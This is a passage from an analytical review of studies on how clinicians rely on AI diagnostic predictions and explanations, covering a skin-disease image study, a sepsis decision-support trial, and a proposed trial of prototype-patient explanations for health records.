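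In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each of 12 images, choosing from hundreds of possible conditions. Without help, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. That rate rose by 25.8 percentage points with the prediction alone and by 21.0 with similar images, but the difference between these gains could again be due to chance.

When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians resist bad advice. However, their accuracy started near 11.5%, so it could not fall much. Accuracy also stays the same when a physician follows bad advice by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong one.

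When 320 medical students did the same task, they relied on the model more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lead author Orson Xu says that "the same explanation can help an expert and mislead a beginner". For similar images, the study gives some reason to worry about beginners but doesn't show a benefit for experts.

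### Wrong predictions of sepsis

None of the papers on ProtoEHR, PPN, ProtoPatient and MEDIC includes a trial comparing clinicians' decisions with and without the prototypes. The most relevant evidence on reliance comes from *Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026), which reports a 2025 test of a sepsis system.

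Seventeen clinicians, including six physicians and seven nurses or paramedics, used two versions of the system. One version gave a fixed summary of the most important features with a clinical interpretation, and the other let clinicians explore the model interactively. Each person judged three patients with each version, and one of the three predictions was deliberately wrong.

Final accuracy was 72.5% with the fixed summary and 74.5% with the interactive version, a difference of one decision out of 51. Clinicians moved towards the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The largest drop in accuracy, 40 percentage points, came when the interactive version gave a false alarm.

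The published percentages work out to the following numbers of people who resisted the wrong prediction:

| | Fixed summary | Interactive version |
|---|---|---|
| With intensive care experience | 6 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| With less experience | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

Three people account for the difference between the versions, and each was judged on one wrong prediction per version, so the difference is only suggestive. Still, clinicians' confidence rose after they used the interactive version, without a matching gain in accuracy. A link from a risk score to a prototype patient's chart would also be interactive, and inexperienced staff might find the chart persuasive for the wrong reasons.

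Fredriksdotter and colleagues recommend a simple default screen with interactive features available on request. They compared two versions that both included explanations, so their study can't show whether either is safer than a risk score alone. It also can't isolate the effect of showing past patients.

### From images to records

Some of these findings probably apply to health records too, because they depend on how people treat advice rather than on the type of data. Clinicians may decide better mainly because they see the prediction, and their responses to the explanation may vary widely. Past patients chosen to match a wrong prediction are unlikely to reveal the error. The sepsis study shows that clinicians can also follow wrong advice about a risk score.

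The size of any benefit is much harder to extrapolate from images to health records. Nicolson and colleagues' participants spent about 20 seconds on each image, including the explanations. Patients in ProtoEHR's MIMIC-IV data have about 100 codes on average, so comparing one patient with three prototype patients could mean reading about 400 codes. A busy doctor might skip the comparison and notice only that the prototype patients died.

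Even with images, unfamiliar explanations may take too much effort to use. Sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring parts of its body rather than by judging whether two pictures look alike, and none of the participants had used heat maps before. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that this made the explanations harder to use, but they did not measure mental effort.

One advantage of records is that a program can put a comparison into words. Participant 5 could not see why the model had matched certain parts of two skulls. For the invented 67-year-old woman, the screen could state that she and the prototype patient both had septicaemia after a heart attack, but that only the prototype patient had kidney failure. A doctor could check this in seconds. The comparison would not show how much each finding had affected the similarity the model calculated, though, so a trial would still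 have to test whether it helped doctors reject bad predictions.

Another difference is that the age of a fetus is a fact, while a risk score concerns something that may or may not happen. Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 30% risk of death, and a doctor had estimated 60%. Her estimate was closer to the outcome for the three in ten who die. If she had moved to 30% for those patients, Nicolson and colleagues' measure would count that as over-reliance, even though 30% was the right estimate.

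Averaging over many patients avoids this problem. Suppose 30% of patients die, and death counts as 1 and survival as 0. The average squared error is then 0.21 for an estimate of 30% and 0.30 for an estimate of 60%, so the more accurate estimate has the lower error.

A trial on health records could use the same three conditions and add a fourth, in which doctors see randomly chosen patients with the predicted outcome. If random patients changed decisions as much as prototypes did, the prototypes' resemblance to the current patient would not explain their effect. To detect a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong predictions that doctors reject, the trial would need about 170 decisions about wrong predictions in each condition, even if every decision were independent, whereas the sepsis study had 17 for each version.
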